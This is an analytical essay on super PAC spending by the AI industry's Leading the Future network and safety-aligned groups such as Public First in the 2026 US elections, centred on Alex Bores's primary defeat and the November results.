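On 16 November 2025, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, learned that Leading the Future had made him its first target. The governor had not yet signed the act. Three weeks later, the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores writes that the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

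He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. Public First Action entered the race after the attacks began, with an initial $450,000, according to NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*.

Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the Bores race at $21.3 million. Stan (2026) reports a slightly higher total in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Counts that include allied groups put spending for Bores at about $19 million. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen financed one of these groups, You Can Push Back. Ripple had been one of Fairshake's main donors, so crypto money helped both sides of the AI fight.

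On any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by roughly two to one, and he still lost. Micah Lasher, who beat him on 23 June 2026, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had made an example of a legislator who wrote a frontier AI law, but the winner was not an opponent of such laws. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Bores had an incentive to say this after losing, but the later results partly support him.

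### What the advertisements said

The best-known advertisement against Bores was about immigration. It reminded viewers that he had worked for Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" (Wright 2026, *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*). Bores answered that he had quit over the ICE contract, and his campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter to one of the groups.

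Wright also quotes a television interview in which Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, explained why he entered politics. Lonsdale complained of "crazy populists" and a "patchwork" of intense measures that would "break all of this". He was objecting to state laws and popular hostility to AI, and the quoted remarks do not mention effective altruists or their money.

Some of the mail did take up online quarrels about AI. Bores's campaign mocked leaflets that it said brought the grievances of technology Twitter to voters who had never heard the word "doomer". These leaflets were the closest the race came to the story about a network of donors, and his campaign evidently thought they helped him.

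Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one video praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", meaning Trump's movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with messages suited to each party's voters.

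Campaign consultants test their messages, so this is reasonable evidence about what persuades voters. If the story about Open Philanthropy had worked on the public, Leading the Future would probably have told it on television, since it had the money and the motive. The story seems to be used mainly with legislators, journalists and people in the technology industry, who already know who the donors are.

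### How the networks spent in the autumn

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then largely stayed out of close races in the general election. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and about $10 million by the end, mostly on safe seats.

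The network said it preferred primaries because spending there was more efficient, since candidates need name recognition and are still forming their views on AI. Its critics thought candidates in close races no longer wanted its help. Both could be true. Spending on a safe seat also buys goodwill from someone nearly certain to be in Congress, which is useful to an industry seeking a federal law.

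In September 2026 the Brockmans dropped a plan to give the super PAC a second $25 million. Greg Brockman told colleagues in an internal message that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (The New York Times, quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*). Curi attributes the decision partly to a revolt by OpenAI employees who wanted stricter regulation, so some of the pressure on the industry's campaign came from its own staff. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

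### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026 and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Leading the Future's largest spending in the general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

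| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the cycle | At least $54M | More than $63M |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, two of those races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Main successes | Bores's defeat; many safe seats | Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel elected |
| Main failures | Graham, and House races in Montana and North Carolina | Bores; most of its Republicans |

The figures in the first two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They overstate Leading the Future's success, because most of its candidates would have won anyway. Public First's record is equally hard to interpret. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, but so did many Democrats and Republicans with no connection to AI that year. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's law, will both sit in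 the House.

Other counts are lower because they include only direct spending for or against candidates. Gage, using election records, finds $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter rules and $27.9 million from groups that want lighter ones, even though the first set of groups began as a counterweight to the second.

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second figure may be too high, because people readily agree that an issue mattered to them when a pollster names it. In pre-election polls cited by HR NEWS, voters did not rank AI high among their concerns. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were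 in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to ordinary zoning rules.

These voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, jobs and land, whereas safety philanthropists had concentrated on biological weapons and loss of control. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of a Politico investigation. Safety groups took advantage of voters' anger, and some encouraged it, as Humans First did in New Jersey, but they could hardly have produced it alone.

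### Leicht's argument about Fairshake

In autumn 2025, before either network had spent much, Leicht argued that Fairshake's method would work badly for AI. He thought it had worked for crypto because politicians lost so little by giving in. Few of them had strong feelings about digital currencies, and hardly any voters would reward them for standing up to Fairshake, so a few conspicuous victories were enough to frighten other politicians.

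AI was different because voters cared about jobs, children and electricity prices, so a politician might gain more by attacking AI companies than he would lose by angering a super PAC. The industry would then have to win the particular races that mattered to it, which costs far more than making examples of a few politicians. Leicht saw further difficulties. Spending against Republicans would mostly have to stay within primaries to avoid helping Democrats. Targets could boast that big technology companies were after them, and pushing too hard would bring out donors on the other side.

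Most of these predictions held up. Opposing donors appeared within months and spent more than the industry's network did. AI was a prominent issue, and Leading the Future retreated to safe seats. His prediction about targets was less accurate, at least in the race where the network tried hardest. Bores lost despite having twice as much money behind him and repeatedly saying that technology billionaires were attacking him.

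The Democratic wave makes the comparison with crypto less clear. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent $166 million in the 2026 elections and, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, "spent big and lost even bigger". Sherrod Brown, whom it had helped to defeat in 2024, won back a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres. If Fairshake also failed in 2026, part of Leading the Future's trouble came from backing Republicans in a bad year for them.

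Election results are also a poor measure of intimidation. A super PAC of this kind succeeds when a legislator decides not to introduce a bill, and nobody records that decision. Bores claims that Democratic leaders told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. By November, however, many were talking about it constantly.

### Who moved first

| Date | Industry | Safety donors and their allies |
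|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | Sam Bankman-Fried finances candidates |
| 2023 | Fairshake starts; Andreessen Horowitz promises to fund like-minded candidates | Policy grants grow; Horizon fellows work in Congress |
| 2024 | Fairshake's campaign; lobbying against SB 1047 | Safety groups sponsor SB 1047 |
| May to July 2025 | Preemption fails in the Senate | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | |
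| Late 2025 | Leading the Future names Bores | Public First launches |
| 2026 | Spending in primaries, then in safe seats | Anthropic's gifts; Guardrails Alliance; individual donors |

There is strong evidence that the safety side spent on elections in response to industry money. Public First's founders and Guardrails Alliance both said that responding to it was their purpose. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had moved him to give. He had watched Fairshake influence candidates in 2024 and didn't want the same to happen with AI.

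But wealthy people close to the safety movement had spent money on elections before, without that provocation. In the 2022 cycle, Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million in disclosed donations, mostly to Democrats. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, campaigned on pandemic preparedness and spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy. Flynn lost his Oregon primary badly, and his rivals made the outside money an issue. Prosecutors later said Bankman-Fried had used his customers' money for political donations.

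Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor from the effective altruism movement, was funding congressional campaigns three years before Leading the Future existed. There is little sign that the industry created Leading the Future in response to him. His super PAC focused on pandemics, FTX collapsed within days of the 2022 election, and the people who built Leading the Future had gained their experience at Fairshake. Bankman-Fried was also a crypto executive seeking friendly rules for his own industry, so he is an awkward example of either side.

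It is harder to tell whether safety-funded policy work provoked the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future. The policy work came several years earlier, and the network targeted Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that a safety group had helped to write. Without that law, the network would have had no reason to target him. Leicht had also heard a rumour that the network would spend much of its effort against politicians and projects aligned with AI safety.

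Yet it launched less than two months after the Senate rejected preemption, its backers' main goal, and the coalition that defeated preemption was much broader than the safety movement. An industry that has just lost so heavily needs allies in Congress, whoever defeated it. In December 2023, two months after Politico's article on the Horizon fellows, Andreessen Horowitz had announced its plan to fund candidates. The publicity may have encouraged the firm, but it was already financing Fairshake for its own reasons.

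The $8.1 million spent against Bores is a rough measure of how much of the campaign concerned safety-backed bills. It was about 15 per cent of the $54 million that Leading the Future reported spending, or 29 per cent of the $27.9 million in direct spending that Gage attributes to the industry's side. Most of the rest supported candidates, many of whom had no record on AI. The true share could be higher, because some of these candidates may have been chosen in the expectation that they would vote against frontier bills.

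Rutinel's race suggests that a frontier law did attract special hostility. Rutinel, who was running for Congress in the same year as Bores, was a prominent defender of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which businesses had lobbied harder over than the RAISE Act. Leading the Future mounted no campaign against him on the scale of its campaign against Bores. There are other possible explanations. Rutinel's seat was competitive, and attacking a Democrat there could have helped or hurt either party, while Bores's Manhattan primary guaranteed national press attention.
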